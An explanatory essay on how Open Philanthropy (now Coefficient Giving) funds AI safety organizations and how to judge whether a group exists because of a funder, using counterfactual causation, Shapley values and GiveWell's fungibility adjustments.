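# Which AI Safety Organizations and Research Agendas Exist Because of Open Philanthropy

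## The funder and the field it paid for

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, is an American organization that advises wealthy donors and directs their grants. It works on more than a dozen causes, including malaria, farm animal welfare and housing policy. Since 2015 it has also worked on AI safety, which covers research, policy work and training meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing very large harm, whether because people use it to make weapons or because its operators lose control of it. For most of the field's history, Open Philanthropy has been its largest philanthropic donor.

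### What AI safety nonprofits do, and why they live on donations

Some of these nonprofits and academic groups measure what AI systems can do. A group at Stanford University built Cybench, a set of tests for hacking ability that developers and government institutes use to examine models before release. Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, publishes data on the computing power behind new models and on how fast they improve. Others work on safeguards. Redwood Research looks for ways to keep an AI system in check even when it is working against its operators, and think tanks such as RAND study how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Much of the remaining effort goes into training people. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact has put more than 4,500 students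 and professionals through online courses. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists all these examples as work that Open Philanthropy supported.

Most of this output is free, which makes it hard to sell. More generally, Coefficient Giving (2025) argues in the announcement of its new name that competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, because a company that builds a more capable system is rewarded at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. Governments could fill the gap, and a few have tried. But Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that their AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have struggled to keep staff.

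These arguments come from a grantmaker looking for more donors, and they hold for only part of the field. AI companies employ their own safety researchers and pay some of them more than any nonprofit can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now does the kind of research that Redwood pioneered. Theorem, which develops methods for proving that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit with Open Philanthropy's support and is now a startup backed by Y Combinator. Safety work therefore has other possible funders, but work that stays independent of the AI companies and gives its results away is hard to finance without donors.

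### Whose money it is, and who decides

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who has led their giving. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. Tuna told Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (Stanford PACS), in the interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that instead of hiring foundation staff they set up a joint project with GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities. That project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

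Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page stated in 2025 that they also cover the grantmaker's running costs. Other donors have recently become significant. Berger reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that these donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion the organization directed to all causes in 2025, though roughly four-fifths still came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

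A board holds formal authority. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four managers of the company that employs the grantmaking staff: Tuna (the chair), Moskovitz, Berger, and GiveWell co-founder Elie Hassenfeld. In practice, the donors have left a great deal to staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her years in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she did not fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI but trusted their judgment anyway. Berger, who came to work on global health and American policy, writes that he too was skeptical at first. The early AI grants therefore depended heavily on a few employees whom the principal donor chose to trust, and other employees might well have sent the money elsewhere.

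That trust has limits. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that its staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures prefers not to fund. It gave the example of some conservative groups working on AI policy. Good Ventures had also withdrawn from several areas altogether in 2024. A nonprofit that relies on this funder therefore has to do work that both the program staff and the married couple behind Good Ventures are willing to support.

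### How a grant works

The funder usually starts the process. An investigator, the staff member responsible for the grant, chooses a person or organization, has a first conversation with them and writes a short memo for senior colleagues. If those colleagues agree that the idea is worth a closer look, the full investigation begins. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, this typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. The investigator asks what the group wants to do, what could go wrong, and how it would use grants of different sizes.

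A longer memo then goes to the investigator's manager and to senior leadership, who normally decide within a week or two. Their approval is formally only a recommendation to a separate legal entity, which makes the payment. This can be the Good Ventures Foundation, an affiliated charity, or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. That entity runs its own legal checks, but in practice the staff decide. More than 99.5 percent of the grants that reached this stage have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024 the median US nonprofit received its money 22 days after approval, and the median foreign university received it after 76 days. Because a separate entity pays, a grantee's accounts may show a payment from the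 Silicon Valley Community Foundation and no mention of Open Philanthropy.

Proposals submitted through an open call don't need the first memo, and neither do renewals that are not much larger than the previous grant. Some senior staff also control a small pool for "discretionary" grants outside the standard approval process.

The terms of a grant matter as much as its size. An organization may spend general support on anything within its mission, including rent, salaries or a program conceived after the grant was made. A restricted grant pays for a particular project. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells recipients of restricted grants to return any money unused by the end date or ask for an extension. It also caps overheads at 10 percent of a grant's direct costs for universities and, typically, 15 percent for other organizations. General support can keep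 an entire organization running, whereas a project grant to a large university may change one research group's work but have little effect on the university's finances.

After paying a grant, the funder requires no formal written report by default. The investigator checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months. As the end date approaches, a grant eligible for renewal goes through another investigation, which gives more weight to what the group has achieved. An organization with one main donor could lose most of its income each time that donor's grant ends.

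Grant approval has sped up considerably. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. The funder approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that draws mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Staff also look for founders when they think an organization should exist and nobody has started it. In this kind of active grantmaking, there may be no applicant until the funder finds one. Berger writes in his letter that many of the funder's best grants required staff to recruit a founder, or in effect incubate the organization, before there was anything to fund.

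### The yearly totals

The table gives the funder's own figures. The first and last rows come from Coefficient Giving, and the middle row from Berger's letter. Fieldbuilding means courses, scholarships and similar efforts to bring more people into the field.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
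| Technical AI safety research alone | $46 million | $157 million | no figure |
| Biosecurity, a separate total | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger, its chief executive, had warned in a March 2026 letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because creating new organizations takes a lot of staff time at the start and moves little money. AI's share of the organization's giving has also grown, from about a third in 2025 to about half of the roughly $2 billion that Smith reports it is on track to give in 2026.

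Funding for technical research grew fastest between 2024 and 2025, more than tripling from a low base. The base was low partly because Open Philanthropy, as it admitted in 2025, had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety work more productive. It said it was catching up. Much of the money is therefore very recent, and it can explain why organizations are growing quickly now but not why groups were founded in 2021 or 2022. The much smaller grants of earlier years, which the totals above don't cover, matter more to those groups' origins.

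The figures have other gaps. The heading makes no mention of AI policy, although the funder supports think tanks and has a policy team in Washington, and Coefficient Giving does not explain where it counts those grants. The figures are for commitments, some of which run for two or three years, so a grantee's spending in a given year may be well below what the funder committed to it. The funder also puts money into the field through investments. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the funder had promised the charity future equity from those investments in October 2026. The figures also exclude what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves.

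### The other donors

A nonprofit that Open Philanthropy turned down did have other places to ask.

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds of its own; Open Philanthropy gave it early operating support.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors for urgent gaps, and was paying for technical research before Open Philanthropy scaled up its own in 2025.
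- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays mostly for academic research, some of it on AI safety.
- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made "AI resilience" one of its areas.

The group of funders is changing quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made small grants to individuals and new projects, is closing, and a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team will replace it, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Far larger sums may come from the AI companies' own shareholders. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Money like that could make the field less dependent on one donor, but it was not available when most of today's organizations were looking for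 their first grant.

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy described its giving and that of Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. Few groups could have raised comparable sums elsewhere, so grantees likely depended on this money. But a large grant does not prove dependence, because another donor might have stepped in or the group might have carried on with a smaller staff. The size of a grant also sometimes depends on what other donors have given. Many of the funder's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. A large grant to such a group is therefore partly a sign that it had other support.

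Smith asked Berger whether AI safety infrastructure such as Redwood would exist without philanthropic funding, and Berger answered that it "clearly would not". His answer is about donations in general, so it could be true even if several donors had been ready to pay. It is harder to say which organizations and lines of research would be missing, smaller or different today if Open Philanthropy had spent its money on something else.

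## What it means to exist because of a funder

Saying that a research group exists because of Open Philanthropy is a claim about what would have happened if the funder had said no, which nobody can observe. The philosopher David Lewis gave an exact version of this idea in his 1973 theory of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. He proposed that when two distinct events have both happened, one causally depends on the other if and only if it would not have happened without the other. A group's founding therefore depends on a grant if the group would not have started without that grant.

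The comparison has to keep the same people, the same plan and the same other donors up to the moment of decision, and remove only the grant. It can't assume that a careful funder would have turned down only less able founders, who would have failed anyway. Lewis called this kind of reasoning backtracking and ruled it out because it changes the past to explain the refusal. He later extended the definition to cover chance, so that one event depends on another if its chance of happening would otherwise have been much lower. This version usually fits better because fundraising is uncertain. A grant that raised a group's chance of opening from 20 to 90 percent made a difference, even though the group might have opened without it.

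The answer also depends on whether we imagine the field without one grant or without Open Philanthropy altogether. If the funder had declined a single grant, it could still have approved the same proposal a year later. If it had never worked on AI safety, the field would also have lacked the courses where the group found its staff and the early support that helped some other donors get started. A group could therefore have survived the loss of one grant but never have existed without Open Philanthropy. To know what the field would lack today, we need to consider the funder's complete absence, but most of the evidence concerns single grants.

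### Paying most, paying first, having the idea, deserving the credit

A funder can provide most of the money in a field that would do nearly as well without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines 500 possible projects, all costing the same. Open Philanthropy can pay for 250 of them a year, and ten smaller foundations can pay for 20 each. In one version, each project does 1 percent less good than the one ranked above it. If all the donors agreed on the ranking, the smaller foundations would pay for the best 200 projects without Open Philanthropy, and the field would lose only about 12 percent of its value, even though Open Philanthropy had been paying for more than half of the funded projects. Real donors disagree about what is best and miss good projects, so the true loss would probably be larger. Sempere also allows that Open Philanthropy might have founded the smaller foundations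 itself, in which case they would disappear with it. Conversely, a donor who gives only 5 percent of a group's budget, but in the month when it can't otherwise pay salaries, may be the reason it is still open.

The order of contributions is a poor guide to what each one changed, though everything after the first donor's check can look like its result. In another of Sempere's examples, a government builds vaccination clinics that few people use until a charity sends out reminders. If the charity had been ready first and the government had built the clinics later, it would be tempting to credit the government with the whole gain, even though neither contribution would be different. Early donors also like to say that their gifts attracted everyone else's money. GiveWell (2011) was wary of such claims and thought that the more outside money a donor claims to have attracted, the more likely it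 is that someone else attracted the donor.

Coming up with the idea for an organization matters most in active grantmaking, when the funder looks for founders. Even then, someone else may have been about to think of the same idea. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, so we would still have calculus if one of them had never lived. But founders who bring their own idea may depend entirely on the one donor willing to fund it.

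How much credit a donor deserves is a moral question. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) quotes the philosopher Leif Wenar in order to disagree with him. Wenar doubts that a donor deserves all the credit for saving a child with a bed net, since the people who developed the nets and the mother who chose to use one also made a difference. A donor can accept this and still be right that the child would have died without the gift. One reader replied that Wenar was talking about how to divide credit, while the essay was about how to decide what to do.

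### Existence, size, date, survival and choice of work

Two people who agree on a lab's history can still disagree about whether it exists because of a funder. In a hypothetical case, two researchers start a lab in 2019 with their savings and a gift from a friend. In 2021 a large funder gives them $2 million, and they grow from three people to fifteen. They also drop a line of mathematical theory in favor of experiments that the funder likes better. In 2023 another donor pulls out, and the funder covers the shortfall in salaries. The funder had no part in founding the lab, but its money probably explains the lab's size, may have influenced its choice of work, and may have kept it from closing in 2023.

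If a second donor would have paid for the same expansion in 2022, the funder only brought it forward by a year. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave a similar example, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Similarly, a grant can cause a lab to open earlier without being the reason it exists. But if the founders would have taken other jobs while they waited, a year's delay might have meant no lab.

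Different parts of a grant can also have different effects. The first $250,000 of a $2 million grant may decide whether a lab opens, and the rest may decide whether it has six people or fifteen. GiveWell (2021) gives a similar example with bed nets, in which the first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average of about $6,700 per life describes neither part. Judging whether a lab's existence was worth $2 million is similarly misleading if a much smaller grant would have been enough to open it.

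An organization's choice of work is the hardest of these to trace to a funder, since its name and staff may be the same with or without the funder. A restricted grant may not be good evidence, even though the contract names the project, because the organization might have paid for that project out of its general budget. In that case, the grant pays for whatever the organization does with the money it saved.

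A funder's refusals can matter as much as its grants. When a group closes for lack of money, every donor in the world has failed to save it. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which someone's flowers die because nobody watered them while the owner was away. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but many people say that only the gardener's failure caused their death, because watering was the gardener's job. Lewis thought that both failures were causes and that it is just odd to mention the Queen's. A funder that had supported the group for years is more like the gardener than a foundation that had never heard of the group is, even if either could have kept it open.

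### When another donor stood ready

Suppose donor B has read the founders' proposal and would fund it, but gives the money to someone else after hearing that donor A has approved a grant. The group would have opened without A, so by the simple definition its founding does not depend on A's grant, even though A paid the first salaries and B gave the group nothing. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In their stock example, one assassin shoots and kills a dictator, while a second, who would otherwise have fired, sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire.

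Lewis dealt with this case by breaking it into steps. By the time A's money is in the bank, B has gone elsewhere, so whether the office opens depends on that money, which in turn depends on A's grant. Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of such steps connects them, even when the last event does not depend on the first. By this account, A's grant caused the group to open but was not necessary for it.

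The chain fails when nobody calls off the backup. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Similarly, donor B might know nothing about A and offer money a week after A's arrives, and the founders might decline because they already have all they can use. The group's opening doesn't depend on A's money at any point, because if A's bank transfer had failed, B's offer would have come a few days later. Most people would still say that A's grant caused the group to open.

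In 2000 Lewis proposed testing for causation by asking whether changes to one event would alter whether, when or how another happens. Small changes to A's grant, such as a later date or stricter conditions, would change the group, while small changes to B's unused offer would not. This test is useful for identifying whose money shaped an organization, but it counts too many things as causes. Eating dinner before taking poison may make the death slower and more painful, but few people would call the dinner a cause of death. Similarly, a donor who altered the details of a group is not necessarily the reason it exists.

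Sometimes two grants arrive on the same day and each is large enough to open the group, so neither donor is a backup. The group would still open if either grant were taken away, but not if both were. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgment about such cases, which makes the cases poor tests of a theory. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many others treat them as evidence that causation doesn't require counterfactual dependence. In practice, the group's existence depends on the two donors together, not on either alone. The group will probably spend the surplus on more staff, so its size depends on each donor.

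Grant records can establish that a funder's money caused a group to open, but not that the group wouldn't exist without it, because they don't include other donors who were ready to fund the group but stepped back.

### What the founders would have done instead

Even when a group would certainly not exist without its funder, the grant adds less than the group's full output, because its people would have done other work. A founder might have joined an AI company's safety team or taken a university post. If a researcher does work worth 100 at the new group and would otherwise have done work worth 60 elsewhere, the grant adds 40, provided nobody else would have filled the other job.

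The same reasoning applies to the staff a group hires. Sempere considers a job that produces 100 units of value and has several qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The world would lose all 100 units without the organization, but nothing without any one applicant, because another would take the job. If the applicants had good alternatives, the organization's contribution would be smaller.

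An organization and its research can also depend on a funder to different degrees. If the founders would have pursued the same question at a university, the funder is responsible for the organization but much less for the research. Conversely, a group might have survived on other money but dropped the one project that no other donor wanted.

### A worked example

Suppose a project has founders F, a large donor A and a backup donor B, who would give a smaller grant. The project is worth 10 units with A's money, whether or not B also gives, and 4 with B's grant alone. It is worth 0 without F or without any donor.

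Removing A lowers the project's value from 10 to 4, a loss of 6. Removing F loses all 10, and removing B loses nothing. Each figure is correct, but together they add up to 16 for a project worth 10. This is a problem only if someone treats the figures as shares of the project's value, as a reader would by adding up reports in which each donor gives the whole difference it made.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for games in which players cooperate, gives contributors figures that add up to the total. Each contributor's figure is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. With three contributors, there are six possible orders.

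| Order of joining | F adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, A, B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| F, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A, F, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, F | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, F, A | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, F | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5.67 | 3.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the founders alone produce nothing, B's grant makes the project worth 4, and A's grant then raises it to 10. The averages add up to 10, apart from rounding. Sempere lists the properties that only this formula satisfies. The values must add up to the total, interchangeable contributors must get the same amount, and the order in which people actually joined must not matter. A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. B gets a little, even though removing B would not lower the project's value, because in one order B's money comes before A's and gets the project started.

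The result changes if the founders could take jobs and do work worth 5 without A. Assuming they choose whatever is most valuable, they would turn down B's small grant, so removing A now loses 5 instead of 6. The Shapley values become 7.5 for F, 2.5 for A and 0 for B. The large donor is less important because the founders have better prospects, and the backup donor no longer matters.

Shapley values also depend on how one counts the contributors. Suppose that A in the original example is two parties, a couple who own the money and a staff who choose the grants, and that both are necessary. Each then gets 2.33, so A's side gets 4.67 instead of 3.67, while F falls to 4.33 and B rises to 1. Sempere found a similar effect in the vaccination example, where the charity's share falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 if the government is counted as ten necessary bodies instead of one. By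 contrast, the loss from removing A's money is 6 whether A is counted as one party or two.

### Should donors decide by counterfactuals or by Shapley values?

Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money, disagree about which of these figures a donor should maximize. Sempere's best argument for Shapley values is an example in which twenty people can either carry out separate projects worth 10 each, for a total of 200, or all join a single project worth 100 that fails if anyone is missing. Everyone who joins the single project can truthfully claim the full 100, because it would have failed without them. People who maximize what they can claim in this way therefore join, and the world gets 100 instead of 200. The Shapley value of joining is only 5 each, so people who maximize Shapley value choose the separate projects.

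Donors face a related problem with each other. In 2014 GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* described two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If one learns of the other's plan, it has a reason to spend all its money elsewhere. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait, which is bad for a charity that needs to hire. GiveWell preferred that both donors be honest and pay half each.

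The case against dividing up credit goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Carter's *Dilemmas* retells his story of a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people on a platform can raise a lift and save them. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place. An equal share of the credit for the miners is at least 20 lives, so someone who compares shares will stay rather than save the ten. But the miners will live either way, and if you stay, the ten others will die. The fifth rescuer is like a backup donor. A funder that wanted its share of the credit for a popular organization might likewise pay for something others would have funded, and neglect an obscure group that had nobody else to ask.

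Parfit was criticizing equal shares, and a Shapley calculation can give the right answer in his miners case, but only if it is set up carefully. If the calculation covers just the five people who could use the platform, staying scores 20 and leaving scores 10. If every combination also includes what you could do elsewhere, leaving scores 28 and staying scores 26. The setup also matters when another donor has already paid. Suppose a $2,000 project worth 15 has received its first $1,000, and a second donor could either complete it or spend $1,000 on something worth 10. An equal split credits the second donor with 7.5 for completing the project, so the alternative looks better, though choosing it would leave the world worse off. Treating the first payment as settled avoids this problem. It leaves only one decision-maker, so the Shapley value equals the counterfactual difference.

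*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends counterfactuals by arguing that if you left a joint mission and the others then abandoned it for something better, your comparison should include what they did. This answers most of the supposed counterexamples, but one difficulty remains. Suppose four rescuers could each save fifty people alone, or save a hundred together if all four take part. If each is certain that the other three will join, each does best to join too, because leaving would save fifty and lose a hundred. All four reason correctly and save a hundred people, but they would have to talk to one another to save the two hundred they could have saved by working alone.

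Counterfactuals seem the better guide for a single donor that can predict how others will behave, while the Shapley value is a useful warning when several donors are still deciding. The choice is easier for the history of AI safety funding, because the other donors have already decided and the question is what would be missing without Open Philanthropy. The counterfactual measures this, as with the loss of 6 in the worked example. Using Shapley values wouldn't avoid the need for evidence, because calculating them requires knowing that the project would have been worth 4 with B alone, which nobody observed.

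### Adjusting for other donors' reactions

GiveWell has tried for more than a decade to quantify such reactions in global health. *The fungibility question* (GiveWell, 2024) compares them to what happens with a wedding registry. If a great-aunt buys the toaster, nobody else will, so her money displaces theirs, which GiveWell calls funging (from "fungibility"). If guests buy six of the twelve place settings, others may want to complete the set, so the first gifts can attract more, which GiveWell calls leverage.

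GiveWell has changed how it counts other funders' spending, and its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates the changes with an invented example. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads the government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the program saves 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250. In 2011 GiveWell would have counted everyone's costs, $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 a life. From 2014 to 2016 it would have discounted the government's money by half, because that money would have been half as effective elsewhere, and reached $7.50. Since 2017 it has counted only the charity's $5,000 as the cost and subtracted the 250 lives from the benefit, which gives about $6.67. The last method comes closest to measuring what the charity changed and is the one that matches Lewis's definition.

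The adjustment can be large. In 2017 it doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity, compared with counting all costs equally. This was because governments and drug companies bore about 60 percent of SCI's costs and would mostly have used those resources less well otherwise. The adjustment cut the estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation by a fifth, because other funders would have paid for some of its bed nets.

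The effect of displacement depends on the chance that someone else would have paid and the value of what they do with the money they save. If the chance is p, and the other use is worth a fraction d of the original program, a dollar achieves (1 − p) + p × d of what it appears to. For a program that gives children malaria medicine, GiveWell put the chance that one of the two big malaria funders would step in at 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. It guessed that money from one of these funders, the Global Fund, would do about 14 percent as much good elsewhere. On those figures, a dollar keeps about 83 percent of its apparent value in Sokoto and 44 percent in Togo. GiveWell gives the difference in replacement funding as one important reason it rated the program in Sokoto about 30 times as cost-effective as handing out cash, and the program in Togo only about 11 times.

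AI safety probably differs from malaria in the second number. If Open Philanthropy funds a group that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would otherwise have supported, the Fund can give its money to another safety group it likes almost as much. With d at 90 percent, a dollar keeps more than 90 percent of its value even if replacement is as likely as it was in Togo. The group that received the grant didn't need Open Philanthropy, but another group may exist only because the grant freed up money for it, and Open Philanthropy might never appear in that group's accounts. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* argues more generally that, for people who steer other donors' giving, what the money would otherwise have done often matters more.

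Donors can also agree on rules that limit displacement. In 2014 a donor told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, for which GiveWell's target was $6.3 million. If GiveWell had fully adjusted for the gift, it would have recommended $1 million less from others, and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have received $7.3 million. They settled on $6.8 million, so the gift raised SCI's income by $500,000. In 2015 GiveWell tried "splitting," which notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016) describe as one funder paying what it considers its fair share of a gap, so that smaller donors have no reason to hold back.

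The fairness and effect of splitting are open to dispute. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argues that Good Ventures was so much larger than the other donors that its fair share was probably above 80 percent. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) adds that unfilled gaps can carry over into the next year, so a small donor's gift this year can leave the large donor less to pay then. Under any splitting rule, the share of a charity's funding that comes from one donor partly reflects what the donors agreed among themselves, so it is a poor guide to what the charity could have raised if that donor had left.

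These calculations assume a fixed amount of useful work to pay for. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell, and in the discussion of *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* one commenter suggested that other donors could now safely give elsewhere, since the grant covered most or all of what GiveWell expected to spend that year. A GiveWell employee objected that many people had thought earlier in the year that GiveWell could use only $500 million to $600 million, but it found more to fund once it expected more money, and its plans roughly doubled. The commenter replied that GiveWell had not yet shown it could spend that much. If the employee is right, a large donor can increase the number of projects worth paying for, and a model like Sempere's, with its fixed list of 500, understates what would disappear with the donor.

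The probabilities are guesses. When a reader asked whether GiveWell's 20 and 65 percent were arbitrary, a staff member agreed that such estimates are "necessarily subjective." GiveWell has one partial check, which is to see who paid for programs that it or its charities turned down. Other funders paid for some of the bed-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded. For 2017, GiveWell estimated only about a 40 percent chance that the next such distribution would go unfunded without the foundation.

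## What counts as evidence that a grant made the difference

Arguments about Open Philanthropy's influence rely on indirect evidence. The kinds people cite, roughly from weakest to strongest, are the funder's share of a group's income, the date of its first grant, the recollections of founders and grantmakers, what happened when a donor stopped paying, and comparisons between groups that narrowly won a grant and groups that narrowly missed one. AI safety has plenty of the weaker evidence but hardly any such comparisons.

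### Funding share

A funder's share of a group's income shows how much the group would have lost if the funding had suddenly stopped, but not whether anyone would have replaced it. A low share is more informative, because a funder that never supplied more than 5% of a lab's budget probably isn't the reason the lab has forty employees, although it may have helped in other ways.

Even a donor's share of a charity's income can be miscalculated, because under American accounting rules a charity generally records an unconditional multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it. Suppose a lab raises $1 million a year from small donors and wins a three-year grant of $3 million. Its accounts will show the large donor providing 75 percent of its income in the first year and nothing in the next two, though the true share over the three years is half. In *Do grants to charities crowd out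 other income?*, Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014) had this problem with British data. They couldn't tell whether charities reported a multi-year grant all at once or spread it out, so they measured its effects over three years and again over five.

Many new projects have no legal status of their own, so they receive money through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts grants for them and usually keeps a fee. The grant record may then show only the sponsor's name, and the project has no separate accounts to check. As a result, the first year or two are the hardest to document, even though they matter most for working out who got a group started. Donor-advised funds can also hide the donor's name.

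The funder's own database is also missing some AI safety grants, and some support isn't given as a grant at all. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* (2022) explains that funding for a historian's blog isn't in the database because Open Philanthropy paid him as a consultant. Published amounts can also change years later. Good Ventures notes on its page for a $265,833 grant to the Urban Institute that it updated the figure in October 2022.

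Regranting can make the original donor look less important than it is. If Open Philanthropy gives $1 million to a training organization, which passes $400,000 of it to a new lab, adding up what each donor gave produces a total of $1.4 million. This counts the $400,000 twice, so Open Philanthropy appears to have provided 71 percent of the money when it provided all of it. The lab will probably list the training organization as its donor, and a reader of its accounts would have no reason to think of Open Philanthropy.

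### Who paid first

The date of a first grant is most useful for ruling out a funder's role in starting a group. A funder that first heard of a group in 2022 can't be the reason it opened in 2019, however much it gave later. Giving first is weaker evidence that a funder made the difference, because another donor may have been about to give.

The relevant date may also be earlier than the first payment. Founders sometimes leave their jobs because a funder has promised them a grant, and in that case the promise made the difference.

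Early donors to policy work may get too little credit. The historian Benjamin Soskis studied the foundations that supported the campaign for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. Soskis (2015), in *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project*, writes that the literature favors the advocacy groups that made the final push, and that their claims can overshadow funders who had laid the groundwork over decades. Similarly, people might credit a think tank for influencing an AI law in 2026 and overlook the fellowship that trained its staff in 2019.

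### What founders and grantmakers say

Founders know things that financial accounts don't show, such as whether they had another offer of funding or would have given up and taken a job. But they also depend on their donors' goodwill. In 2014 the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank on policy toward poor countries, held an event with its first donor, Ed Scott, who was stepping down as board chair. CGD's *Reflections and What's Ahead* (2014) quotes the think tank's president, Nancy Birdsall, telling the audience, "We would not be here today without what he did." She may well have been right, but she could hardly have told that audience that someone else would have funded CGD.

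Grantmakers are tempted to see their own grants as decisive, and they choose which stories to publish. A former member of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team wrote in a 2026 essay that many of the most impressive successes they knew of were too sensitive to publish, and asked readers to take this on trust. That is plausible for policy work, where publicity can embarrass the officials involved. If so, the public record understates what the funder achieved. But outsiders can't check whether the groups behind these successes had other donors, and they don't see the full list of failures. The essay was also meant to persuade people to become grantmakers.

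Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a founder tells a current donor that the group would have managed without the donor's money. Documents from before the grant decision would also help. Open Philanthropy's investigators asked applicants how they would use grants of different sizes, and the answers would show what founders planned to do with less money. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their need, but they wrote those answers before they knew the outcome.

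People also tend to be more certain that philanthropy made a difference overall than that any one gift did. Nearly everyone Soskis interviewed about the health law was fairly certain that donors had helped to pass it, but found it very hard to attribute the effect to a particular initiative or moment. Similarly, people in AI safety may be right that Open Philanthropy transformed the field but unsure which groups needed its grants.

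### A donor's claim put to the test

Open Philanthropy paid historians to examine such claims in other fields. One came from Scott, who made his fortune in software and told an audience that he had created his institutions "because nobody else was doing what needed to be done." For *The Founding of the Center for Global Development*, Soskis interviewed the think tank's three founders, other staff and outside experts, and concluded that the claim largely holds up.

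The evidence that Scott's money made the difference is fairly concrete. When he became interested in the debts of poor countries around 2000, he found no organization working on debt forgiveness that he could give to. The Overseas Development Council, the think tank most like what CGD became, closed at the end of 2000. Scott pledged $25 million in November 2001, and researchers left secure jobs to join because they knew about the money. Other donors followed with $10 million in the first three years.

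But Scott needed other people and some luck. He originally wanted to fly former presidents around the world to lobby for debt relief. By Scott's account, Gene Sperling, President Clinton's former economic adviser, steered him toward a think tank at a meeting in 2001. The guests at that meeting had recently worked together on a debt-relief campaign, so they were already an active network. Two advisers separately recommended Birdsall, whom many interviewees considered the main reason the think tank did well. The attacks of September 11, 2001, then made American politicians more interested in poor countries, and the new Gates Foundation was looking for groups to fund.

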